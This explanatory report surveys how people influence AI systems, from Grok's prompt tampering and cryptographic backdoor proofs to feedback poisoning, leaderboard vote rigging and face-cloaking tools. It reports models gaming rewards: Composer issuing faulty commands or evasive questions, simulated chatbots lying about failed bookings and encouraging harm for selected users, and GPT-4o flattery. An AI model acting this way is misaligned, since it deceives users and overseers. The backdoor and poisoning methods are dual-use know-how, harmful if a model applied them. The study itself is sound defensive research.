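Employees can influence a model by objecting openly. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google chose not to renew the contract, though the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Employees who protest can also lose their jobs. Google fired about 50 employees in 2024 after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

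An engineer can also object more quietly, by asking for another test or declining to approve a release. Agnew and colleagues add that designers can, even against their employer's wishes, build in ways for users to change a system.

Changing a model in secret is different, because colleagues get no chance to judge the change and it may bring legal liability. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations for several hours. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) cites a reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

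The change altered an instruction and left the model's weights as they were. An instruction in the system prompt accompanies every question, so it could affect answers about baseball. xAI could undo the damage by reversing the edit. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, and promised more checks on employees. It also began publishing Grok's prompts. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. If both accounts are right, its controls failed twice in about three months.

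Review can't guarantee that an approved instruction will work as intended. In July 2025 xAI removed another instruction after Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, says that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts".

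The best-known case of interference with training is harder to assess. In October 2024 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with model training. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that the intern belonged to an advertising technology team, and that ByteDance said the episode had not affected its commercial projects or its large language models. Online posts claimed that the interference had disrupted more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost millions of dollars. ByteDance called those claims exaggerated (TechNode, 2024), but the headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, put the damage at $10 million. ByteDance's statement is good evidence that it dismissed someone for interfering, but weaker evidence about the cost, which the company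 had reason to play down. Nothing in the statement suggests that the intern planted a backdoor.

### Backdoors that testing can't find

Grok's users noticed the change within hours, but a skilled trainer could plant a behaviour that nobody notices. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no practical test would reveal it.

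In one example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. It can then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them how to change a few insignificant digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan.

Honest training produces a classifier *h*, which outputs +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). The dishonest trainer instead produces a classifier *h̃* and a key. Anyone with the key can turn any input *x* into a nearby input *x′* for which *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish *h̃* from *h* noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Undetectability against a white-box tester, who can read every weight, is a much stronger guarantee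 than against a black-box one.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can give any classifier a black-box undetectable backdoor, meaning one that testers can't feasibly detect by querying the model. The method uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with a public key can check. The altered model treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest, and changes its answer when the signature is valid. A tester who found an input on which the original and altered models differ would have forged a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the signature check, since this construction doesn't hide it.

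The white-box proof concerns a much simpler kind of model, called random Fourier features:

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ + *bᵢ*)) )

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each *gᵢ* at random from a bell curve, leaves them fixed and learns only the weights *wᵢ*. A dishonest trainer draws the *gᵢ* from a distribution that looks the same but contains a hidden direction. Adding the key to *x* moves *x* in that direction, which shifts every angle in the formula by about half a circle. This reverses the sign of every cosine, and therefore of the whole sum, so a refusal becomes an approval.

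To detect the backdoor, a tester would have to distinguish these *gᵢ* from honestly sampled ones. This problem, called Continuous Learning With Errors, is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in general lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can find those. The trainer only needs to tamper with the random numbers, so they can use the client's own data and run the agreed algorithm exactly.

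#### How far the proofs reach

The white-box proofs cover networks with one hidden layer of random, untrained weights. Developers of large language models train all the layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor would survive that training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) reports that nobody had tested the construction on a real architecture. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can also recover the hidden key by subtracting one from the other.

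*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out another weakness of the lattice-based construction, which is that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The paper's own construction works in deep networks and gives the key holder a large, provable advantage. It makes very different inputs produce almost the same output. But it requires a random, frozen first layer and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, conditions that ordinary language models don't meet. Another approach covers language models in theory, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that is still far too slow to be practical.

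The black-box result means in practice that a client who can only query a model cannot rule out a backdoor by asking it more questions. The proofs don't show that any of today's large models has a backdoor, or that inspecting their weights is pointless.

People who only supply data can't plant backdoors with this kind of protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for poisoning through labels. The poisoned model can learn the secret rule for a trigger only if ordinary training can learn it from labelled examples, and in that case a defender with as many examples can learn it the same way.

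Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules about sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the backdoored models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, neither the models nor the defenders did better than chance. However, the defenders in these experiments had labelled examples of the trigger, and in practice getting those examples is the hard part.

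### Open models and their supply chain

Anyone who publishes a modified model can affect everyone who downloads it. Fendley and colleagues reported that the four most popular models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had more than 250 million downloads between them. A model may pass from its developer to someone who fine-tunes it and then to someone who compresses it, and any of them can change its behaviour.

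In 2023 the security company Mithril Security edited an open model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, then uploaded it under the name of its real developer, EleutherAI, with one letter missing. The demonstration, called PoisonGPT, required no access to EleutherAI's systems, but it relied on people not noticing the misspelling.

Microsoft (2026) distinguishes model poisoning from malware in a model's files, which can run as soon as someone loads the model. Ordinary malware scanners look for malicious code, but a poisoned model's behaviour is in its weights. Microsoft built a scanner that gets a model to repeat fragments of memorised training data, looks for possible triggers in them and checks how each affects the model's attention and output. It found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner may not have to recover the exact phrase. Microsoft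 tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reported few false alarms. The scanner needs access to the weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

Memorised text doesn't always reveal a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) generated 512 unprompted passages from a model with a planted obsession with Harry Potter, and only one was related to Harry Potter. The paper's own method also worked on a published model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where topics that are politically sensitive in China stood out more than any others. The paper attributes this to deliberate censorship added after pre-training. Hidden behaviour can therefore come from a model's original developer as well as from someone who tampers with it later.

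Searching for triggers directly has had mixed results. *ToxScreen* tried about 24,000 random tokens on each model and ranked them by how often they caused the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had put it on the list, and a real auditor couldn't be sure that the list included it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models by examining only their weights. The method failed on all 16 models where the attacker had adapted to it. These models were small, and one had 360 million parameters.

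*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes several years of research on detecting backdoors for IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Examining the weights worked best on small models when clean models were available for comparison, while searching for triggers worked better on larger models. A positive result doesn't prove sabotage, because models can develop similar weaknesses on their own, such as identifying cows by the grass behind them. The research teams also couldn't be sure they had completely removed a backdoor after finding it. They found no coordinated attacks with hidden triggers when they checked public model repositories, but that finding is only as reliable as the detectors.

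### Keeping one person from changing a model unnoticed

Operators can use much the same controls on models as on other important software. A second person should approve each change to the data, objective, code, weights or system prompt, and the software should block any change without that approval. xAI had a review process, but someone got around it. Under separation of duties, the person who writes a change can't release it. Logs should be stored where the people they record can't edit them. Reese and colleagues also point out that Apple frequently replaces the computing environments that run its cloud AI, which makes it harder for an insider's change to last.

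A developer can sign its datasets and finished weights so that anyone who downloads them can check that they match what it released. It signs a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that in practice changes if even one weight does. A user who checked for EleutherAI's signature would therefore detect a tampered copy of its model, but the check wouldn't reveal a backdoor that somebody planted before the developer signed the file.

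Reproducible training can help with that. The operator records the data, code, settings and random numbers so that another team can repeat the training and compare the results. The team can save money by checking only short stretches between saved copies of the model. Results can differ slightly even without tampering, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order. The result of Goldwasser and colleagues means that the trainer also mustn't choose the random numbers alone. The client can supply them, or several parties can generate them together.

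A client who can't check the training can add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. This disables a backdoor that depends on changes to the input much smaller than the noise. However, a trainer who expects this defence can design the backdoor around larger changes, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

Mandatory review also strengthens the position of staff who object to a change, since it can't go ahead until someone agrees to approve it.

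## Giving feedback to systems that keep learning

Many chatbot operators train later versions on what users type, click and keep, so users can influence a model even though they can't edit its weights or system prompt. Far more people can do this than can label data or train a model themselves. They see very little of what becomes of their contribution, because operators list what they may collect but rarely publish how much of it they use.

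### What operators collect in 2026

Chatbot operators mostly collect conversations and ratings, but operators of coding assistants collect more. GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train on data from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. The data includes prompts, the code around the cursor, file names, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and suggestions the user accepted or changed. Accepting a suggestion can therefore work as a rating, even if the programmer only wanted to finish a function.

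Each of the big consumer chatbots has a setting that stops training on ordinary use, but rating an answer can override it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on the entire conversation if someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule for Claude. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, feedback on one answer also sends Google the last 24 hours of the user's chats, including any files in them.

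| Operator | Product | How to stop training on ordinary use | What a rating adds after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Opt out in the data controls, or use a temporary chat | The whole conversation |
| Google | Gemini | Turn off Keep Activity, or use a temporary chat | The feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, kept for up to three years |
| Anthropic | Claude | Turn off model improvement, or use an incognito chat | The whole conversation, kept for up to five years |
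| GitHub | Copilot, individual plans | Opt out under "Privacy" | Nothing, since the opt-out covers ratings too |

A person who wants some influence and some privacy can opt out, then rate only the conversations they are willing to share. Before rating a conversation in Gemini, they may want to consider what else they discussed that day. Someone who wants to contribute nothing would need to avoid using the rating buttons.

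Opting out doesn't undo earlier training. Anthropic stops using a person's stored chats in future training runs once they opt out, but the data stays in models it has already trained and in any training already under way. Anthropic may also still train its safety models on conversations that its safety systems flag. OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub don't train on data from business accounts by default.

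These rules change often. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared six developers and found no clear way to opt out at Google or Meta, while Amazon's written policies didn't mention training on chats. But Google's current notice describes a way to opt out.

### Memory, retraining and continuous updating

A chatbot can remember a user's name without any change to its parameters. Its memory is usually a set of notes that the operator stores with the user's account and adds to the model's input in later chats. These notes affect only that user, who can edit or delete them. OpenAI has separate settings for memory and training, so a person can turn off either one and keep the other.

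Ratings affect other people only when the operator trains on them, which most operators do periodically. OpenAI, for example, released five major updates to its model GPT-4o in about a year, each with new training. A thumbs-down in March might have no effect until May, if it has any at all.

Some systems update much faster. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its model Composer on how programmers respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens of use, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the result and releases it. In one comparison with users, the new version's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. One programmer still has only a tiny share in each update,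 because the reward signal is so noisy that Cursor needs very large batches to make any progress.

### Why a rating can't supply a new answer

A rater who works for the operator may write an ideal answer, but a user with a thumbs-up button can only react to what the model has already written. Training on such reactions changes the ratio π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*) from the DPO formula, which compares an answer's probability in the model being trained with its probability in the starting model. The ratio starts at 1, and training pushes it up for an answer with a thumbs-up and down for one with a thumbs-down. DPO needs pairs of answers, but most user feedback marks a single answer as good or bad. A related method from 2024, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), applies the same ratio to this kind of feedback.

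Training on thumbs-up ratings changes a model's output most when the model already gives the rated answer fairly often, but not nearly always. Suppose the training triples an answer's probability. An answer that the model used to give 20% of the time now appears 60% of the time. One that it gave once in 100,000 replies now appears three times in 100,000, which nobody will notice. A user would also need 100,000 attempts, on average, to see that answer and rate it. An answer that the model already gives 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points.

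If a chatbot gives the right opening hours for a rural clinic in half of its replies, users can vote those replies up. But if it has never learned the hours, it will give other wrong answers when users vote the wrong ones down. Other kinds of feedback can add new content. A programmer who corrects a suggestion creates text that the model did not write, and GitHub's list includes modified suggestions. At Google, human reviewers who read a sample of chats also suggest better responses, so a complaint may lead to an answer that the model would never have produced.

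### Voting for a falsehood

The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day after it posted racist messages. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) classes this as poisoning, because Tay trained on some of its past conversations, and points out that the people responsible needed only a Twitter account. But some of the worst posts came from a function that repeated whatever a user typed, which involves no learning.

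A modern chatbot doesn't usually change during the day, so an attacker has to influence it through the operator's next round of training. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user could do this with prompts and ratings alone. The attacker writes prompts that make the model state a chosen falsehood in some replies and the truth in others, then rates the false replies as good and the true ones as bad. Ratings have the most effect when the model is about equally likely to give either kind of reply, so the attacker wants a mix of both. With these prompts, GPT-5 stated the falsehood 43% of the time, and two open models with about 7 billion parameters did so 47% to 68% of the time.

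The main experiments used the open model Zephyr-7B. The researchers imitated the records that such a user would leave and mixed them with ordinary preference data. Of the 2,000 training examples, 10% were poisoned. For one falsehood, about an invented animal, the model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice tests before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% when the attacker had also included the test question. The model's score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed.

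When the researchers asked about the animal without offering any answers to choose from, the model mostly went back to answering that the animal didn't exist. This held for training sets of up to 5,000 examples with up to 40% of them poisoned. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the false description appeared in 16% of answers. A possible reason is that the model was very unlikely to produce that description unprompted in the first place. A rise from 5% to 65% multiplies the probability by 13, but if the model would have produced the description once in 100,000 replies, multiplying by 13 raises that only to about one in 7,700.

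Insecure code was easier to encourage. The attacker favoured programs that don't check whether they have connected to the genuine server, and the trained model wrote such code in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen something a model has already learned to do than to make it contradict facts it has learned. That makes attacks on coding assistants more worrying than attacks on encyclopedic facts, especially since a program without the check still runs normally.

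Ordinary feedback did little to weaken the attack. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time before poisoning, and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. As with the 250 gibberish documents in pre-training, little else in the data contradicted the poisoned examples. A large operator may have millions of ratings, though, and nobody has shown that 100 poisoned ones would still be enough.

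The training method also matters. With DPO in place of KTO, the false description of the animal appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable, but 11% is far below 65%. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar limit when 10% of the DPO pairs favoured hostile remarks about AI. Two models learned to prefer the hostile answer in nearly all the training pairs, but only sometimes produced one on new prompts. DPO rewards a model for widening the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers, which it can do by making the rejected answer rarer without making the preferred one common.

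### Flattery without an attacker

Honest ratings can also make a model worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

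In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI partly attributes its model's flattery to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and did not measure how much the ratings contributed.

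A few expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt "slightly off", but the company released the update because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. That user trial couldn't have helped much to detect flattery, because it relied partly on the same kind of approval used in training.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test by Meta. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would get a heart from the user. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, but the researchers raised the share to 10% in the training data. Each heart therefore carried about 110 times as much weight, relative to a reply without one, as it did in the raw traffic. Because few people react, those who do can have an unusually large influence.

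Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, giving the heart score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on real users. Hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. The model's tone became more bubbly, and the 0.3 version lost more helpfulness than the 0.1 version. Strong optimisation also led the model to repeat affectionate goodbyes, which drew hearts. The researchers had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot the following week. That is some evidence of satisfaction, but a company would want people to come back whether or not the answers had helped them.

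In simulations, the same kind of training has taught chatbots to do much worse than flatter users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the approval of users played by language models. The chatbots learned to tell customers that failed bookings had succeeded, because customers disliked hearing about errors. In conversations resembling therapy, they learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

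When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their backgrounds and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity then showed no difference from the original model. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor in which the trigger is a type of person. The result suggests that users' ratings may most affect how a model treats people like them, and that an average over all users can hide that effect. The users were simulated, often crudely, so the experiment shows what approval training can produce but not how often this happens in commercial products.

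Cursor's faster cycle has produced its own examples. The company originally threw out cases in which Composer issued a faulty command, so the model learned to issue faulty commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems by changing the reward. They argue that such tricks are easier to spot with real users than in a simulation. That seems reasonable when the model visibly fails to write code, but less convincing for flattery, because the user may be happy with it.

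### Votes on public leaderboards

People can also influence models by voting on a site that no AI developer runs. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site ranks models from these votes using the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes before the site lists a model, so one vote is at most 0.1% of a newly listed model's total.

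A vote can affect development as well as publicity. Developers test unreleased models on the site under false names, and Arena gives them the results and conversation data to help them improve the models. Visitors' votes can also influence which version a developer releases. Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

Hiding the models' names is meant to stop people from voting for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that simple statistics on word use could identify a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. The researchers then simulated adding dishonest votes to 1.7 million past ones. Raising the fifth-placed model to fourth took 322 votes, and raising it to first took 3,127. Near the bottom, 381 votes moved a model up four places. Casting the 322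 votes required about 18,000 prompts, because the chosen model appeared in only a small share of the pairs.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes a strategy that avoids most of that waste by voting on every pair. The formula links all the ratings, so a vote against a rival helps the model being promoted even when that model isn't in the pair. In the paper's simulations, raising a model's rank took only hundreds of new votes. Chatbot Arena said in early 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. It already had some protection against automated voting that the simulations left out.

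### Acting so that a trained agent misjudges its situation

A person can sometimes get a different result from a trained system without changing it, by behaving in a way that its training didn't prepare it for. Gleave and colleagues showed this in 2019 with simulated wrestlers and runners. They trained an opponent that collapsed on the ground in odd positions, and a runner that should easily have passed it fell over instead. When they hid the opponent's position from the runner, the runner coped well again.

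The clearest evidence comes from KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In 2022 Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent by playing it repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. Amateurs could easily beat this opponent, so it hadn't become good at Go. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

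People can also learn the trick. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, used it to beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. But finding the weakness had taken a lot of computation and unlimited practice against the program, which few people have with a commercial system.

KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others by training new opponents against each. The new opponents won 91% of games against the version that had trained on the ring positions, 81% against a version that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and 78% against one with a different kind of neural network. Most of the successful attacks were new variations on the ring. Even in a game with exact rules and a clear winner, the defenders had fixed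 the examples they knew about but not the underlying mistake.

Outside games, people have found simpler methods. In July 2023 activists in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Each car treated the cone as a hazard and waited for a person to remove it.

### What operators do, and what they lose by it

Limiting how much each account can contribute makes an attack more expensive. For a leaderboard, the cost of *N* actions is roughly

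⌈*N*/*m*⌉ × *c*_account + *N* × *c*_action + *c*_detector

where *m* is the number of actions each account may take, *c*_account and *c*_action are the costs of an account and an action, and *c*_detector is the cost of learning to recognise the chosen model. ⌈*N*/*m*⌉ means *N*/*m* rounded up. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* puts the total at about $440 if there are no defences. With a limit of 50 prompts per account, the 18,000 prompts in the example above would need 360 accounts. Rejecting repeated prompts would add about $2.20 for each new one, or nearly $40,000 if the attacker needed a new prompt every time.

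The paper suggests setting the limit at, for example, the median number of queries from honest users. About half of those users would then reach it, and the operator would lose the later votes of its most active contributors. Requiring a login makes accounts harder to create, but it also changes who takes part and what they are willing to ask. A limit on chatbot ratings has a similar drawback, because someone who works in Welsh all day and reports every grammatical mistake looks, from the numbers alone, much like someone pushing a single idea.

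Anomaly detection looks for unusual patterns in a person's votes. The leaderboard researchers calculated how likely an honest voter was to cast each series of votes and flagged the least likely series. This caught attackers who voted at random when their chosen model was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking in those votes. The operator can publish a slightly falsified ranking and look for people who follow its errors, but this also gives honest readers a less accurate ranking. Anomaly detection also treats unusual taste as suspicious, the same problem operators have with labellers who disagree in good faith.

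An operator can hold feedback back until a person or another model has reviewed it. Composer's five-hour cycle leaves little time for human review, and automatic review has had mixed results. When Williams and colleagues had a model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot in the booking test stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk customers out of booking. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the data, didn't help much, although it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests.

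Reviewing feedback can also remove fair complaints. Meta's users rarely gave hearts to refusals, so the reward model learned to give refusals low scores, even when they were appropriate. Han and colleagues tried filtering out the examples that caused this, saw little improvement and relied on a separate safety score instead. Some of those users were presumably right that the chatbot had refused a harmless request, but a filter based on the operator's safety rules can't easily detect a valid objection to those rules.

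Testing each new version before release catches only the problems the operator thinks to test for. General benchmarks did not detect the false claims that Hillel and colleagues planted, or the manipulation of the 2% of simulated users. In April 2025, OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery. It has since promised to add one and to let behavioural problems block a release even when users like the new version. Rejecting or withdrawing a version also discards useful feedback along with the bad. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it also removed changes intended to improve memory and bring in more recent data.

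## Protecting a face from recognition systems

Face recognition can identify people who have never used the system, rated its answers or agreed to take part. They can interfere with it at enrolment, when a company collects their published photographs, or at the query, when a camera takes a new picture of them.

### From a photograph to a name

A recognition system finds the face in a picture, then crops and straightens it. Wenger (2023), in *Reclaiming Data Agency in the Age of Ubiquitous Machine Learning*, describes what happens next. A feature extractor, *f*, turns the face into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its training has placed pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart. The system then compares the new embedding with a gallery, which is a database of embeddings from earlier photographs with names attached. A common measure is cosine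 distance:

D(*a*, *b*) = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The distance is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. If the distance is below a threshold, the system treats the two faces as the same person. Verification compares a face with one stored picture, as when a phone unlocks. Identification searches the whole gallery for the closest match.

Adding someone to a gallery doesn't require training. The operator runs the extractor on photographs of the person and stores the results, so a published picture usually affects the gallery but not the model's parameters. Clearview AI, which sells searches to police forces, built its gallery from billions of pictures on social networks and other sites. PimEyes lets the public search for a face.

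The best systems rarely fail to find the right person. One of NEC's algorithms failed in 0.15% of searches in NIST's tests, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had ranked first in the latest round. These tests rely heavily on mugshots and border photographs, and a blurred picture from a street camera is harder to match.

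### Cloaking photographs before publication

Fawkes, which the University of Chicago group released in 2020, works much like the group's later tool Glaze, but with another person's face in place of another artist's style. It alters a photograph so that its embedding moves close to that of someone who looks very different. A company that collects the altered photograph stores this misplaced embedding under the user's name. The embedding of a later, unaltered photograph of the user should then be far from any that the company has stored under that name.

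LowKey, from 2021, alters a photograph to move its embedding away from its original position in several recognisers at once. Its developers hoped the change would also work on recognisers they had never seen.

Both tools did very well at first. *Fawkes* (2020) reported at least 95% protection in its main experiments and 100% against services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++. LowKey cut the accuracy of Amazon's and Microsoft's services to below 1%. Even so, *LowKey* (2021) warned that the tool would not work every time and that specially built systems might defeat it.

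### Why a published cloak ages

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that no cloak of this kind can protect people for long. A user has to choose a cloak before publishing a picture and can't change it once somebody has copied the file. The company chooses its recogniser afterwards and can switch whenever a better one appears. Because faces change slowly, photographs of someone at 20 can still identify them at 30. A cloak therefore has to fool every recogniser built in those years.

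The researchers tested this on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. For one celebrity at a time, they cloaked every picture of that person in the gallery, then tried to identify the person from uncloaked photographs. The cloaks worked well against an older recogniser, raising its error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%.

The company could defeat these cloaks just by waiting. MagFace, a recogniser published in March 2021, defeated Fawkes, including a major update released the following month. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a recogniser that the researchers adapted from CLIP, an OpenAI image model released in the same month as LowKey. Switching to a newer cloak didn't protect the older pictures. One recogniser was wrong every time when all of a person's pictures had the updated Fawkes cloak, but only 6% of the time when half of them had the original one.

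A company that doesn't want to wait could use the cloaking tools to train a system that defeats them. The researchers cloaked a set of public photographs and trained an extractor to give the cloaked and clean versions similar embeddings. After that, people who cloaked their pictures were no harder to identify than anyone else. A separate detector picked out cloaked pictures with 99.8% precision and recall, so cloaking could draw police attention to the people who use it. The LightShed team later used Nightshade in a similar way to train a system against it.

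The researchers used tidy celebrity photographs and knew of no commercial recogniser based on CLIP. Those details affect how quickly a cloak fails, but the person still has to cloak a photograph first, and the recogniser's developer can respond later.

### One clean photograph among twenty

Suppose a gallery holds 20 photographs of Alice. She cloaked 19 of them, and each is at a distance of 0.9 from her real face. A friend posted the other one uncloaked, and it is at 0.3. The closest photograph of anyone else is at 0.6, and the system accepts matches below 0.5.

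When a camera photographs Alice, the system finds the closest picture in the gallery. This is the friend's picture, at a distance of 0.3, so the system returns Alice's name. It does not use the average distance of her pictures, which is 0.87, so 1,900 more cloaked pictures would make no difference. Without the friend's picture, the closest face would be the stranger's at 0.6, and the system would report no match.

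Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found the same weakness in their experiments, where a single unaltered picture broke the protection. Fawkes had looked stronger partly because its developers also considered systems that train a classifier on all of a person's pictures. In those systems, many cloaked pictures can outweigh a few unaltered ones. Systems that search large galleries more often use the closest match.

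Alice could still be recognised even if she cloaks every picture. If each of 20 cloaked pictures has an independent 5% chance of matching her, the chance that none of them does is only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%. Results for pictures cloaked by the same tool are probably somewhat correlated, so the true figure would be higher, but still below the 95% for a single picture.

The Fawkes paper proposed decoy accounts as a remedy for clean pictures that leak. These accounts hold altered pictures under another name. The embeddings of the altered pictures lie near the user's real face, so they compete with the clean ones. Most adults who use social media have photographs that were posted before cloaking tools existed, and a company can avoid the decoys by searching only those.

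### Newer tests and replies

Commercial services now match most pictures cloaked with Fawkes. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared photographs with their cloaked versions and found that Fawkes, at its middle setting, protected 17% to 19% of them against Amazon's service and 2% to 3% against Face++. A method that adds digital make-up protected 25% to 41% against Amazon's service and 5% to 7% against Face++. These rates are a long way down from 100%, though the test is harsh because a company rarely holds the clean original of the same picture, and two different photographs of a person match less closely.

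Newer cloaks do better in published tests. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) introduced FaceCloak, which needs only one photograph of the user. It generates eight synthetic pictures of them with different poses and lighting, then finds a single mask that shifts all eight towards a very different identity. It allows larger changes around the eyes, nose and mouth, which recognisers rely on most. The user can add the same mask to every later photograph.

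In tests with 500 people and more than 10,000 pictures of others, the closest match was the wrong person for 81% to 88% of FaceCloak's pictures, on average. When the searcher looked at the top five matches, as a police officer might, the right person was missing for 75% to 83%. The searches compared an altered picture with a gallery of unaltered ones, so the result applies to someone who posts under a pseudonym and doesn't want the post linked to their name. Yahn and colleagues tested open models, mostly from 2015 to 2021, and no commercial service. Fawkes also did well against the recognisers of its day, so FaceCloak's results may not carry over to newer ones.

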